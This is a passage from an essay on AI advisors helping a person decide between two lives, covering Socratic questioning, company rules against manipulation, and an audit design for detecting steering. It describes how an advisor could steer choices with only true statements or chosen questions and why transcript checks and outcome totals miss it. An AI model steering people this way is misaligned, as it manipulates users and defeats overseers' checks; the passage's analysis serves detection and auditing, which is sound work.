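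"Complete agency" also overstates what Ana would get. Although none of the 720 messages contained a recommendation, the advisor could still choose among them based on the choice each would lead her to make. If it added "I think you should go", she would know which way its selection might lean and could ask for the best facts on the other side. Withholding its opinion would help her mainly if she deferred to it so completely that she would stop thinking once she heard it. Even then, she could ask for the facts first and the recommendation a week later.

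### An advisor that asks questions

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI modelled on Socrates, which would help people examine their moral reasoning through dialogue instead of telling them what to conclude. It might ask Ana what she would miss most in each life, or whether she would want her own child to give up a career for the farm. She would have worked out any ranking herself and could explain it, which also answers part of Hills's objection to taking moral conclusions on trust.

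An advisor can also steer a person with questions. "When did you last drink from your grandfather's well?" brings the well to mind as effectively as a statement would, and an advisor that can foresee her answers can choose its questions accordingly. It has less control over what she makes of the questions if it cannot predict some of her answers.

There is not much evidence on advisors of this kind. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), researchers gave 3,793 British and American adults four scenarios, each testing a known bias, such as sticking with a bad plan because one has already invested in it. One group saw AI advice that encouraged them to reflect on their decisions. The researchers concluded that AI could make people's decisions less biased, depending on its design and on the bias. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites a finding that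 making people think before they accept an answer can reduce over-reliance, but takes more effort. Neither result shows how questioning affects a choice like Ana's, where no one has an unbiased answer to compare with hers.

### Published rules, and checking them

AI companies have included similar aims in documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It also says that influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign of manipulation. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told OpenAI's models not to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant facts.

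These rules suit an AI with something to hide better than Ana's advisor, which has no agenda beyond her good and might be comfortable telling her that it had put the job last for her sake. The request to encourage independent thinking addresses her problem more directly, but it is also the hardest to check.

Checking a transcript for false statements can expose an advisor that lies, but not one that steers people using only true statements. Counting how many people chose each option can also fail to reveal steering. Suppose 100 undecided people consult an advisor, and 50 of them would go abroad if they heard the relevant facts in random order. An advisor that steered each person toward a life it had chosen for them might also send 50 abroad, though not the same 50.

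An auditor could test how much the advisor's presentation of facts influences people's choices, which transcripts and totals don't show. The auditor would record which choice the advisor privately favours for each person before the conversation. The advisor would then select and arrange the facts as usual for half of the people, while a separate program would draw relevant facts at random for the other half. If people did what the advisor favoured 60% of the time with random facts and 95% of the time with the advisor's selection, the selection would be making a large difference. Some of that difference might come from explaining things better, so the auditor would still have to read the messages.

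Such an audit needs access that only the company can give, and someone must be able to record the advisor's private preferences accurately. Lack and colleagues point out that a chain of thought may not be an accurate record. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar problem with disclosures of purpose, which depend on what the company deploying the chatbot chooses to report. They argue that the law should make these disclosures binding and open to audit.
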